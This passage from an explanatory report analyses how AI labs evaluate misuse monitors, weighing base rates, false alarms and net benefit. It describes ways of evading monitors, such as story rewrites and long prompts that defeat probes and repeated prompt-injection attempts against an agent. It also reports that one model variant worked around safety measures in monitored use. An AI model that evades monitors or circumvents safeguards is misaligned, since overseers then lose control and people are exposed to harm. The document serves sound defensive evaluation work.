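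Other work supports the basic design. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that combining probes with LLM classifiers could outperform either alone for the same amount of computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

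### When the base rate is too low to measure

A laboratory can find out whether a monitor is better than nothing by labelling a sample of flagged exchanges and comparing the share that are harmful with the review threshold. If nine of 1,000 flagged exchanges are harmful, the monitor raises about 110 false alarms for each harmful exchange it catches, whatever the base rate is. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a laboratory that labelled random exchanges instead would have to label about a million to find ten harmful ones.

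The flag rate also limits how many harmful exchanges a monitor can be catching. If it refuses 0.05 percent of exchanges, the harmful ones it catches can't be more than one in 2,000 of all exchanges. But neither method reveals harmful exchanges that the monitor misses. Similarly, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, worked around safety measures in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions during internal use, but that figure counts only the cases that monitoring caught.

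When harm is rare, the best policy depends almost entirely on the base rate multiplied by the value of a catch, measured in false alarms. The monitor with 90 percent sensitivity and 0.1 percent false positives is better than flagging nothing if this product is above 0.0011, and better than flagging everything if it is below about 10. Suppose the base rate could be anywhere from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000, and a catch could be worth 2,000 to 50,000 false alarms. The product then ranges from 0.002 to 5, so the laboratory should use the monitor across that whole range.

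The same range is too wide to choose between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro as monitors. Flash is better when the product is above about 0.036 and Pro when it is below, so the laboratory would first have to narrow down the base rate or the value of a catch.

### When the tests are staged

Attacks are far more common in test sets than in real traffic. A developer can correct for that by putting realistic base rates into the formula, but the correction assumes that staged attacks are as easy to detect as real ones. That assumption can fail badly. Kramár and colleagues found that a simple linear probe missed 14 percent of short attack prompts but 99 percent of attacks placed in very long prompts.

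Tests can also omit a kind of harm altogether. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured and that appeared during internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

A laboratory may still be able to decide whether to use a monitor when it is unsure of the monitor's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is 45 percent instead of 90, the break-even value of a catch doubles from 111 false alarms to 222. A laboratory that values a catch at 1,000 false alarms should still use the monitor. An error of a factor of ten or more in the false positive rate would change the break-even value more, but a laboratory can measure that rate on real traffic.

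Choosing between monitors is harder. If one monitor misses fewer attacks of every kind at the same false positive rate, it is better whatever the mix of attacks. But Kramár and colleagues found no monitor that was best on all their test sets, so the ranking of their monitors depends on how common each kind of attack is.

### When attackers adapt

People who know that a monitor exists may change their requests until one gets through. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6 percent of short attack prompts, but 42 percent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Sensitivity measured on old attacks is therefore likely to overstate the share of new attacks that a monitor will catch.

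Net benefit treats exchanges as independent, which causes a separate problem when an attacker can try repeatedly. Anthropic's system card reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Adding probes to Fable 5.1 cut the share of successful attempts from 57 to 13 percent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. Anthropic calls these conditions highly permissive because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios.

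If an attacker needs only one success, the laboratory should count the attackers it stops instead of the attempts it blocks. By that measure, the probes were of very little use in this test. They would be more useful if the laboratory suspended accounts after repeated flags, because each failed attempt would then make another attempt less likely.

A monitor can be worth using across a range of sensitivities. At 10 percent sensitivity and a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it breaks even when a catch is worth 1,000 false alarms. If a catch is worth 10,000, the monitor is worth having even though most attackers evade it. This assumes that a catch prevents the harm rather than just delaying it. The calculation can't show which monitor will hold up best against attacks nobody has tried yet.

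### When one case could be a catastrophe

If a missed case could kill thousands of people, a laboratory might accept a billion false alarms to catch one. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, its best policy would then be to flag everything, which in practice means not offering the service. At a base rate of 1 in a billion, it would be to use the monitor. The choice depends on guesses about the base rate and the number of false alarms a catch is worth, and testing the monitor can't settle either.

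A laboratory can reduce the problem by dividing traffic into topics, because flagging everything is more reasonable in a narrow topic where misuse is common. For example, Fable 5.1 blocks requests to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs because attackers use the technique more than defenders do, even though some users have harmless reasons for asking. It allows the same work on source code.

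For the remaining traffic, the laboratory can set the highest false positive rate that users will tolerate and choose the monitor with the highest sensitivity at that rate. This choice doesn't depend on how bad a catastrophe would be, but it does depend on the chosen rate if the monitors' ROC curves cross.

The laboratory should then check what its budget implies. Suppose raising the false positive rate from 0.05 to 0.10 percent would catch two more of every 100 harmful exchanges. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, each additional catch would bring 2,500 more false alarms. If the laboratory values a catch at a million false alarms, rejecting this trade is inconsistent unless it believes that harmful exchanges are at least 400 times rarer than that.

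### What a monitor evaluation should report

An evaluation should give readers enough information to put in their own base rate and costs:

- **Sensitivity at stated false positive rates.** The developer should measure false positives on real traffic, with separate figures for groups such as security professionals, and sensitivity for each kind of attack. Both need margins of error. A monitor with no false alarms on 800 harmless prompts could still have a rate of almost 0.4 percent.
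- **An assumed range of base rates,** with the evidence for it, such as the share of reviewed flags that were real.
- **Net benefit compared with flagging everything and flagging nothing,** over a stated range of values for a catch and including the cost of any second check.
- **Review load,** meaning how many exchanges go to each stage and how many reach a person. If reviewers can't handle them all, the developer should report realized net benefit.

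For the two-stage design above, the report could include this table, with net benefit in harmful exchanges caught per 10 million exchanges.

| Base rate | Share of flags that are real | Catch worth 100 false alarms | Catch worth 1,000 | Catch worth 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 15% | 840 | 894 | 899 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% | 30 | 84 | 89 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2% | −51 | 3 | 8 |

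At the middle base rate, the classifier makes about 500,000 checks and flags 5,090 exchanges. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take a person 424 hours. Flagging nothing is the best policy only when the base rate is 1 in 1 million and a catch is worth 100 false alarms. Flagging everything is worse than the monitor in all nine cases, and its net benefit is about zero at best.
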